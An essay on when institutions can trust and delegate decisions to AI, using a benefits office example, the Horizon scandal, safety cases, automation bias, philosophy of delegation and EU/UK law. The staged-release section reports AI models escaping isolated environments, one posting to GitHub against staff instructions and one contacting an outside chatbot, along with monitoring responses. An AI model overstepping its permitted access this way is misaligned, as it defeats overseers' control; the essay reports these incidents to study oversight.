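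Judging missed appointments falls between these kinds of task. An office could have three officials and the model separately decide the same 300 old cases. At half an hour per case, this would take the officials about 450 hours in total. If each pair of officials agrees on 80% of the cases, and the model agrees with each official about as often, then the model differs from the officials about as much as they differ from each other. With 300 cases, chance could move each figure by about five percentage points. The office should also give the officials some of the same cases again a few weeks later to see how often each one changes their decision. It would still have to examine the cases on which everyone agreed, because the officials may all be wrongly refusing people whose buses no longer run.

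## What evidence entitles anyone to trust a system

An office that has tested a model on old cases still has to decide whether to depend on it for new ones. To *trust* a system means depending on it without being certain of the result, so nobody needs trust to use a sum they have already checked. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and *reliance* as what people do. The two can differ because a clerk may have to use a program they distrust.

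The trust a system deserves depends on how it behaves and on the evidence of that behaviour. People may instead base their trust on its maker's reputation, or on how long it has run without visible trouble. If they trust a good system too little, they reject correct advice, and if they trust a bad one too much, they act on its mistakes.

### Horizon and the presumption about computers

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfalls Horizon showed. Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015 a sub-postmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash to an outlying branch. The screen did not clear, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 transfer each time she pressed Enter. It recorded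 four transfers, so the accounts included £24,000 that had never existed.

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office itself prosecuted most of them. One, Seema Misra, was pregnant when she was jailed in 2010 on a charge of stealing £74,000. In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls and that its original version was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

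Horizon processed most transactions correctly, but that was weak evidence against any particular sub-postmaster. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce an account every month, and a fault creates a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000. The system is right 99.99% of the time and still produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft also causes a large shortfall in one account in 10,000, half of the large shortfalls are false. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any rare error. Prosecutors looked only at accounts with shortfalls, so they needed to know what share of those shortfalls were false.

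English law made the mistake easier. Under an Act of 1984, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, as the Law Commission had recommended, and the courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. This saves courts from having to hear expert evidence on routine records such as phone bills. But a defendant needs records of faults to rebut the presumption, and in these cases Fujitsu and the Post Office held them. Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for such material. "Working properly" is also a poor test for software, because a program with a fault that affects one account in 10,000 will seem to work properly on almost any day that someone inspects it.

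The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how to change it. The ministry proposed to exempt routine material, such as text messages and photographs, from any new rule. A modest reform would require anyone who relies on disputed figures to hand over the system's fault and change logs.

Convictions that relied on Capture, an accounting program some Post Office branches used before Horizon, were still in dispute in 2026. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that an influential group told the Post Office in June there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe.

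### Setting out the case for a system

Instead of presuming that a system works, a regulator can make whoever wants to use it explain why others should depend on it. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case for this purpose in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case begins with a claim that could turn out to be false, then gives the arguments for it and the evidence for each argument. A small one for the benefits office's model might look like this:

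- Claim: in its first year here, the model will make no more than ten wrong decisions out of 50,000.
  - Argument: the model is very rarely wrong on cases like those in the tests.
    - Evidence: it passed 30,000 test cases without a failure.
    - Evidence: a second panel rechecked a sample of the answers that the first panel had accepted.
  - Argument: the office's new cases are like those in the tests.
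    - Evidence: staff compared the test cases with last month's claims by district, language and type of excuse.
  - Argument: the office will use the same model that the testers examined.
    - Evidence: a daily check compares the model's weights and settings with the tested version.

A critic can attack whichever part looks weakest. If the office left out the argument about new cases, the 30,000 passes would not support any claim about its own claimants. Feakins and colleagues find the same kind of gap in a published outline of a safety case for AI. The outline cites test evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new type of cyberattack, but gives no argument for why that evidence is enough.

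Many certifiers prescribe a process, such as a set of documents and a level of test coverage, and check that the developers followed it. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a committee of American experts for the National Research Council, argues that good process is too weakly linked to good software to count as proof. A factory can test a sample of its products to judge its process, and from that judge the products it didn't test, but software developers rarely make the same thing twice. The committee wanted developers to state which properties they claim, at what level and under what assumptions, and then to support those claims with evidence. As a rule of thumb, reviewing the case for a system should cost at most a tenth as much as building that case.

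Daniel Jackson based *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* on the committee's study, so the two are not independent endorsements. He cites a radiotherapy machine in Panama that gave patients fatal overdoses in 2001, although the American regulator had certified it. He says a third party should be able to audit the case, which should leave no gaps for the certifier to fill and should not assume without evidence that components fail independently. The case can also require more confidence in some properties than in others. The benefits office, for example, could more easily tolerate a model that requests an unnecessary document than one that wrongly stops a payment.

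Airliners built under DO-178B have been very safe, which is some evidence for relying on a prescribed process. The direct approach also needs some evidence about process, because without records no one can show that the software in use is the software that testers examined. This approach may also cost more than anyone will pay. In that case, the committee wrote, developers may have to simplify the system or not build it.

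### Arguing for what one wants

People who write a safety case usually want to use the system, and people who set out to support a conclusion tend to find support for it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case. In a 2009 official review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

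Safety engineers call such documents "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases would have bad effects on what AI developers believe, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of design until the system is retired. Developers can then change the design when they find a danger. If they write the case just before release, they can only defend what they have built. Similarly, an aircraft engine is safe mainly because of its design, and firing birds at it is only one of the checks.

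Starting early helps, but a developer still has a motive to select favourable evidence, and can do so for years. A more direct remedy is to have someone argue the other side. OpenAI adopted a version of this in September 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. When a team makes its case for a training run, a colleague from outside the team writes a dissenting report on the flaws in that case, and the team has to answer it. Several senior reviewers then read the case, and any one can veto the run. A dissenter who works for the same company may still hold back, so outsiders should see the case as well. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the similar point that an explicit argument helps third parties notice what a developer's risk assessment has missed.

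### Safety cases at AI companies

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues complained that AI researchers mostly wrote about safety cases for a system's release. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

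OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November 2026. It divides a model's life into three stages, research, use by staff and outside release, and a model must pass a safety review before entering the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, reports that the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once staff start using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, so OpenAI tests it beforehand, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work.

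These reviews contain the main parts of a safety case, but Jackson would want someone independent of the developer to check them. OpenAI has made a start on this. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announced that four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and the evaluator METR, would assess OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

### When doubt about the tests outweighs the tests

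The benefits office's claim of at most ten wrong decisions a year seems well supported if new claimants resemble the old ones. By the rule of three, 30,000 test cases without an error support a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, or about five wrong decisions out of 50,000. But the office can't be certain that new claimants are similar. It might see a 5% chance that they differ so much that the model gets 2% of their cases wrong.

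| | Chance | Wrong decisions a year | Share of the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases resemble the tests | 95% | up to about 5 | up to about 5 |
| New cases differ, and 2% go wrong | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |

If there is a 5% chance that the new cases differ enough from the test cases for the system to get 2% of 50,000 decisions wrong, that adds 50 to the expected number of wrong decisions. The upper limit from the test results is five. Another 30,000 test cases without an error would lower the expected number by only two or three, while halving the chance that the new cases differ would lower it by 25. That chance would have to fall to 0.5% before it added only five.

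The 5% is the office's judgement, but leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero, which is harder to defend. The office could base the figure on how often earlier systems behaved much worse in use than in tests.

### Staged release and monitoring

In any actual year, the office will probably see a handful of wrong decisions, but it may see about 1,000. It should not expect a number near 55. A system that makes about 1,000 wrong decisions a year is easy to detect once it is in use.

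At 50,000 decisions a year, the model makes about 960 a week, and a bad model would get about 19 of those wrong. If officials recheck 150 randomly chosen decisions each week, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of a bad model's errors in the first week. If the office stops the model as soon as they find one, a bad model would make about 20 wrong decisions on average instead of 1,000, and the 50 in the table would fall to about one.

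At half an hour per decision, these checks would occupy two officials full time. If a model was wrong 2% of the time, the chance that they would find no errors in three weeks would be only about one in 9,000. After three weeks without an error, the office could check far fewer decisions and watch mainly for changes, such as the end of a bus service. This calculation assumes that officials recognise every wrong decision they check. If they missed half of the errors at random, they would still have a 78% chance of finding at least one in the first week. They would never find a wrong decision that they all considered correct.

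Releasing the system in stages, for example by starting in one district, limits the harm while these checks go on. That district has to include the kinds of case that could cause trouble, or good results there will be little evidence of how the system will do in other districts.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged release that revealed problems the company's tests had missed. During limited use inside the company, staff told a model built for very long tasks to post its results only on the messaging service Slack, although the task's own instructions asked for them on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on this and other failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions.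 When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is OpenAI's own account and the replay was small, but it shows why supervised use can reveal problems that a fixed set of tests misses.

Detecting a problem helps only if someone acts on it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but staff did not stop the job until about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of any future delay will probably come from deciding whether to give the order.

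### Appeals, delays and decisions that can be undone

Appeals bring in information the office lacks, such as a payslip or a bus timetable. They can also help the office detect a bad model. If a bad model wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year and one in ten appeals, the office will receive about two justified appeals a week, far more than a good model would cause. But people who are wrongly excused will not appeal, and many who are wrongly refused may not know they can.

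Someone also has to look at the complaints together. Many sub-postmasters later recalled that staff on Horizon's helpline had told them nobody else was having such problems. Each then had only their own accounts to set against the Post Office's confidence in the system. A count of similar calls might have suggested a common fault.

An office can accept weaker evidence for decisions it can reverse. It can pay a wrongly refused benefit later, although that may not help someone who has already lost their home. Nobody can give back time spent in prison. So the safety case should include estimates of both the number of errors and the harm that would remain after correcting them.

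Delaying when a decision takes effect can make it reversible in practice. If a penalty takes effect after four weeks and weekly checks usually expose a bad model within one or two, the office can cancel most of the wrong penalties before anyone loses money. Delay also harms claimants who are waiting for money to pay rent, so it makes sense to delay only adverse decisions and let favourable ones take effect at once. Some systems, such as missile defence, must act too quickly to allow time for an appeal.

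### Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Organisations often answer doubts about a system by having a person review its decisions. This works only if reviewers can tell which decisions are wrong. Raees and Papangelis call accepting wrong advice *over-reliance* and rejecting right advice *under-reliance*. The share of decisions that reviewers accept measures neither, because a high share may mean that the system is usually right or that reviewers aren't really checking.

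One review covered 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Attempts to improve people's judgement of the advice, for example by explaining it, helped in seven studies, made things worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results are only a rough guide to how professionals behave.

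But professionals also defer to automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The expert analysts who mostly followed an AI agent's randomly chosen preferences are a more recent example.

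This does not contradict the Swedish screening trial, in which radiologists found more cancers with a program's help. A good program can improve the average result even if its users miss many of its mistakes. But the office should not count on reviewers to catch the mistakes of a bad one.

Suppose officials review all 50,000 of the model's decisions, correct 45% of the wrong ones, and reverse one in every 1,000 right ones. The 45% is about the rate at which the experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions.

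| | Model wrong in 1 case in 10,000 | Model wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 5 | 1,000 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 2 | 450 |
| Errors that reviewers introduce | 50 | 49 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 53 | 599 |

With these figures, reviewing everything does more harm than good if the model is as reliable as the tests suggest, and still leaves 599 errors if it isn't. The result depends heavily on how often reviewers reverse correct decisions. But the full review would take about 25,000 hours a year, and checking 150 random decisions a week would deal with the bad model much faster with less than a sixth of the work.

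Reviewers of a very reliable model also get almost no practice at finding errors. If the model makes one error in 10,000 decisions, an official who reviews 20 decisions a day would see an error about once every 500 working days. By then, the official would probably no longer be reading carefully.

The random checks should work better if officials decide each case before they see the model's answer. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide in more than one step, which lets researchers see whether the advice changed their minds. Deciding first takes longer than approving an answer on the screen, but it is practical for a sample as small as 150 cases.

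The National Research Council's committee regarded operators as part of the system. If a system is dependable only when people act in a certain way, the evidence should include an estimate of how likely they are to do so. The office could estimate this by planting decisions it knows to be wrong among those its reviewers see, much as airports test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. The planted errors have to resemble the model's own, or reviewers may find them too easily. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, the office can reasonably claim they would catch at least half of such errors.

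## Which decisions people should keep even from a competent machine

Suppose the benefits office has good evidence that its model judges missed appointments better than its officials do, and that someone will notice if the model gets worse. The fourth premise of the case for delegation is that people may then let the model decide.

### Weizenbaum and the informed outsider

Joseph Weizenbaum rejected this premise in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In a passage that Moor quotes, he called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or psychiatrist knows that nobody could tell a computer. He admitted that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought any intelligence a computer had would be alien to human concerns, so it would judge people as an outsider judges another culture.

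Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat members of a remote tribe better than any of them could, and a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at choosing antibiotics. He also complained that Weizenbaum never clarified whether "bases" meant the computer's internal workings or the reasons it could give. A computer might one day support a sentence with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, and Moor saw no reason people would have to reject those.

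This is a good answer to "always and necessarily". It is less effective against someone who already accepts that the decisions are correct, and Moor himself allowed that there may be good reasons not to give outsiders the power to decide. A French judge might know English law perfectly and still have no right to sentence anyone in London. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, H. S. Thompson thought that a computerised judge with no sense of shared humanity would lack compassion and could not take responsibility for its decisions. Testers might be able to detect a lack of compassion in the judge's sentences, but the point about responsibility is harder to answer with test results.

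### Moor's three maxims

Moor judged delegation by whether it served human goals. He looked at three rules that sound sensible and found an exception to each.

The first proposal is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. Moor saw its appeal, since a computer that told people which shoe to put on first would intrude pointlessly, however well it chose. But he thought that if a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many lives, there would be a powerful moral case for letting it decide, even if people would have liked to do so themselves.

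How strong the case is for keeping a decision from a machine depends partly on who wants to keep it. A doctor who enjoys making diagnoses has little claim against patients who would die of the doctor's mistakes, but a patient has a much stronger claim to decide whether six more months of life are worth another course of chemotherapy. Some decisions are also valuable mostly because a person makes them. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik, in *Computers in control* (1999), imagined "Gift-Perfect", a system that works out what would please someone's mother on her birthday, orders it and pays. It might choose better presents than her children do, but a present is also supposed to show that the giver has thought about her.

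Moor's second maxim is that computers should never make decisions that people make better. He made an exception for work so boring or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of quality, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights. Kuflik agreed, provided the mistakes would not seriously affect life or health. One could add that the people spared the work should not leave others to bear the consequences. A model slightly worse than the benefits office's staff would spare them some tedium, but claimants would suffer from the extra mistakes.

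The third maxim is that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. Moor imagined computer-driven cars that cause far fewer deaths than human drivers, but whose accidents rise sharply when people override them. He thought the case for removing the override would then be persuasive. Waymo's record suggests that computer-driven cars can be safer than human drivers, at least for serious injuries on the roads its cars use.

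Kuflik argued that people can keep a limited override instead of an unlimited one or none. A pilot should not take over from a reliable autopilot because he thinks he can save 5% of the fuel, but he should if the plane is flying into a mountain. In an invented example, a fleet of driverless cars would crash ten times in a million journeys with no override. If passengers may take over whenever they like, they prevent five of those crashes but cause 40, for a total of 45. If they may take over only when an alarm shows that the sensors have failed, they prevent four and cause one, for a total of seven. A system that is safer than people overall can therefore be safer still with a narrow override.

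Kuflik thought people must keep what he called background oversight, reviewing the system's performance from time to time and withdrawing its authority if necessary, even where nobody should be able to intervene in individual decisions. In his essay, which Weckert (2007) reprinted after Moor's in *Computer Ethics*, he argued that Moor probably agrees, since Moor gave people a "continuing responsibility" to ask whether a computer is competent and whether using it serves their values.

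### Goals and values

Moor's one prohibition was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them come first. These include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and seeking truth. People judge every other decision by these values and have nothing further by which to judge the values themselves. If a computer changed them, for example to favour the welfare of computers over that of people, nobody could use the new values to show that it had made a mistake. Conn (2017) discusses a similar principle of human control in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* It would have people choose whether and how to delegate decisions, "to accomplish human-chosen objectives".

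Moor thought his prohibition would leave computers a wide range of decisions. Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that people cannot keep computers from choosing values, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. Conn's example of a car that picks its passenger's destination illustrates this. Even when it is clear that the passenger wants to eat, choosing a restaurant requires weighing price, distance and taste.

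A technical setting in a system for allocating donated organs can hide a value judgement. Suppose a hospital has one liver and two patients, and wants to give the liver to whoever will gain the most life from it. The figures are invented and, for simplicity, the forecasts are assumed to be certain.

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without the transplant | 4 years | 6 months |
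| Survival with the transplant | 40 years | 10 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 36 years | 9.5 years |
| Gain within the first five years | 1 year | 4.5 years |

A system choosing which of two patients gets a liver might pick the younger one if it counts survival over a whole lifetime, but the older one if it counts only the next five years. A programmer might choose five years just because the hospital's records don't follow patients any longer than that. The programmer would then have decided how to weigh urgency against long-term survival, perhaps without anyone at the hospital knowing.

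Deborah Johnson is right that nobody can give a computer only the facts and keep all the values for people. But a hospital can find a setting that reflects a value choice, have doctors and patients debate it, publish what they decide and change it later. It can also run pairs of invented patients through the system to look for priorities that nobody chose. Moor's prohibition then works as a duty to look for the value choices in a system and make them deliberately, though people may not find them all.

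Sentencing is harder to delegate in this way. English law requires judges to consider punishment, crime reduction, reform of offenders, public protection and reparation to victims, but does not rank these purposes. If a 19-year-old with a drug problem commits a burglary, a long sentence protects the neighbours for longer, while treatment may do more to reform him. Whoever passes the sentence has to decide whether protection or reform matters more in his case. Moor's prohibition covers setting priorities among basic values, so on a strict reading it rules out letting a computer sentence people by itself.

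Parliament could avoid this by ranking the purposes in advance, but then it would be settling cases "in the dark", as Hart put it. A computer trained on past sentencing decisions would have its own ranking, which no one had voted for and which might be hard to discover. The case for letting a computer allocate organs by published priorities is therefore stronger than the case for letting it set prison terms, even if it is equally good at both. It could still help a judge by finding similar cases or pointing out that a proposed sentence is unusually long.

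### Who answers for the decision

Someone who accepts all this may still object that a computer cannot answer for what it decides. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a grave decision may wrong someone, there must be somebody who can answer for it.
2. Only a moral agent, meaning someone who can understand moral reasons and be a proper target of blame, can answer for a decision.
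3. A computer is not a moral agent.
4. If a computer makes the decision, nobody else can answer for it.
5. Computers should therefore not make grave decisions.

Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, would keep *original* decisions, such as writing the rules of a sport, for people. She would let computers make *derivative* decisions, such as a referee's, if a person accepts responsibility for them. In her example, a nurse follows hospital guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and the woman has a heart attack while she waits. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse.

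She defends the first step by pointing to what victims would lose without it. Someone who has suffered serious harm can gain something from telling the person who did it, "you have wronged me", and from having others recognise the wrong. She thinks nobody can say this to a computer, any more than to a heart attack. She counts judges' decisions as derivative, but this seems doubtful for sentencing if a judge has to rank the purposes of sentencing.

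Philosophers disagree about the third step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Daniel Dennett and William Bechtel thought computers might one day be responsible for what they do, while John Snapper thought they could choose deliberately but could not have attitudes such as regret. Kuflik thought ruling out silicon moral agents in advance was comparable to racism. But he did not think the present question depended on whether computers could be moral agents, since people choose whether to put a computer in charge.

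That makes the fourth step the weakest. A computer can be responsible for a refused benefit in the sense of causing it, as a gale causes a tree to fall. Being responsible can also mean being able to give reasons, listen to objections, apologise and make amends, all of which the people who built and deployed the system can do. John Ladd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, adds that "one person's being responsible does not entail that other persons are not also responsible". On this view, the head of the benefits office who delegates decisions to a model is as answerable for its refusals as for those of her staff.

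The usual objection is that being in charge isn't enough to make someone blameworthy. Porter's thesis lists control and knowledge among the conditions of moral responsibility, and discusses the worry that autonomous systems leave a "responsibility gap" in which nobody meets them. For example, when a model wrongly refuses a claimant, the head of the office could not have foreseen which claimant it would be, the developers never saw the case, and the official who sent the letter didn't make the decision. An AIhub article describes a similar "accountability vacuum", in which nobody controlled every link in the chain and the system acts faster than people can respond. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* adds that a screen can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people feel distant from the harm they do.

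This is a serious objection to blaming the head of the office for one particular refusal. But if her tests suggested about five wrong decisions a year, she knew that some claimants would suffer, though not which ones. She can explain why she thought that number acceptable, what she did to find the victims, and why she did not leave the decisions to her officials. Ministers already answer in this way for departments whose individual decisions they never see. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, also cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia, wanted owners of software that greatly affects people to compensate those it harms even when nobody was at fault. Owners would then at least have no incentive to avoid looking for mistakes.

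An office can also assign responsibility to the wrong person. The Post Office made sub-postmasters answer for shortfalls reported by its accounting system, Horizon, although they could neither inspect nor repair it. An official who has to approve a thousand of a model's decisions a day would be in a similar position. So the argument supports a condition on delegation more than a ban. Every grave decision should have someone who can answer for it and who has the power to change or stop the system.

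### When handing over authority is rational

Kuflik compared trusting a computer with trusting a doctor. A patient can reasonably follow a well-recommended doctor's advice without checking each step, because nobody can be an expert in everything. But the patient should stop following it if the doctor is drunk, rambles or prescribes something bizarre. Deferring to an expert is compatible with moral autonomy as long as the patient stays alert to such signs.

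Kuflik applied this to the Therac-25, the radiotherapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses. When one patient cried out in pain, a technician denied that the machine could have burned him. Kuflik thought staff should have been ready to believe the patient and shut the machine down, though he did not think they should have given the radiation by hand.

A bad decision about a benefit is harder to spot than a burn or a drunken doctor. Kuflik argued that people qualified to hand over a decision must also be qualified to review it later. That is true at first, but twenty years later the officials who knew how to judge an excuse may have retired, and their successors may have learned the job by watching the model. Kuflik saw part of this danger, and warned that people who lose touch with the experience behind a program will make their own fallibility worse.

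The office also needs a practical way to take the decision back. At half an hour each, 50,000 decisions a year would occupy about 15 full-time officials. If the office has dismissed them all, its right to switch off the model is of little use because no one is left to decide the cases. It could keep a few officials deciding a random share of the cases, which would preserve their skill and provide a comparison with the model.

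### Reasons, a hearing and an appeal

A claimant is also owed reasons, a hearing and an appeal. The reasons let her see whether the office misunderstood something. The hearing lets her supply a missing fact, such as that her bus was cancelled, before the decision takes effect. The appeal gives her a second decision from someone who did not make the first.

According to the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2023), an applicant turned down by a computer may have no idea how it reached its decision, cannot challenge the computer directly and may not know whom to petition instead. The blog adds that even specialists may be unable to explain some systems' outputs.

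Language models have made parts of this easier. A model can read her letter, respond to each point and write out reasons in plain words at any hour. Those reasons may not be the real ones, although the same is true of a judge's. Models help less with an appeal, because the same model will probably repeat its mistake and a different one may make it too.

Many people would also like a person to listen to them, even if this does not make the decision more accurate. That is a good reason to offer a human hearing to anyone who faces a grave loss, but a weaker reason to require one for everyone, since some claimants may prefer to explain an embarrassing illness to a machine.

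### Where the law draws the line

European law gives people a qualified right to a human decision. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), nobody should be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract makes necessary, that a law authorises or that the person explicitly consents to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

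The word "solely" leaves a loophole, which courts have narrowed. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, a German credit-scoring company argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Earlier that year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's decisions to close some drivers' accounts were automated, because staff had played little more than a symbolic role in them.

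In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not suffice. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

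Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened it. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by computer if they tell the people affected and let them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These limits might well apply to the benefits office, because so many excuses concern illness.

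The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, including those that assess claims for public benefits or help courts apply the law, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard its output or stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

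Both laws are closer to Kuflik's position than to Weizenbaum's. The AI Act does not require a person to make each benefit decision, and a government can authorise fully automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR if it provides suitable safeguards. The main exception is in courts, where the preamble to the AI Act states that AI may support judges but a person must make the final decision. Human oversight protects people only if the overseers notice the machine's errors, and experienced professionals often miss them.

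### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of AI companies have argued about a much larger transfer of authority. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and thought that in many cases it should. Supporters cited driverless cars and argued that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases. Moor had used the same example in 1979, but only to argue against a general right to override computers, and he thought computers should not decide basic values.

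Mills cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had told the *New York Times* in February that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he wanted people to have agency over the future.

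Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for a handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

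Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went beyond slogans by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

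Amodei's distinction is close to Moor's, and Deborah Johnson's objection applies to it too. Driving a car is a task and writing a constitution is governing, but a system that decides every benefit claim in a country does some of both. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as Mills describes it, raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. He added that this judgement could be "derived from human values". Under Moor's prohibition, people would still have to decide which values those were and how to rank them.

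People may also hand over authority without deciding to. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. He said that people shared this view because they thought it inevitable, not because they agreed it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Moor had similarly worried that economic incentives could easily lead people to stop asking whether a computer was competent and why they were using it.

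On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails he wants in an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping AI a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction.

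British law still allows a computer to make a benefit decision. This is consistent with Burnham's principle if control means being able to notice and correct mistakes, but how long the correction takes also matters. People never lost control of Universal Credit in that sense, yet changing the rules took a court case and more than three years from Danielle Johnson's first claim.
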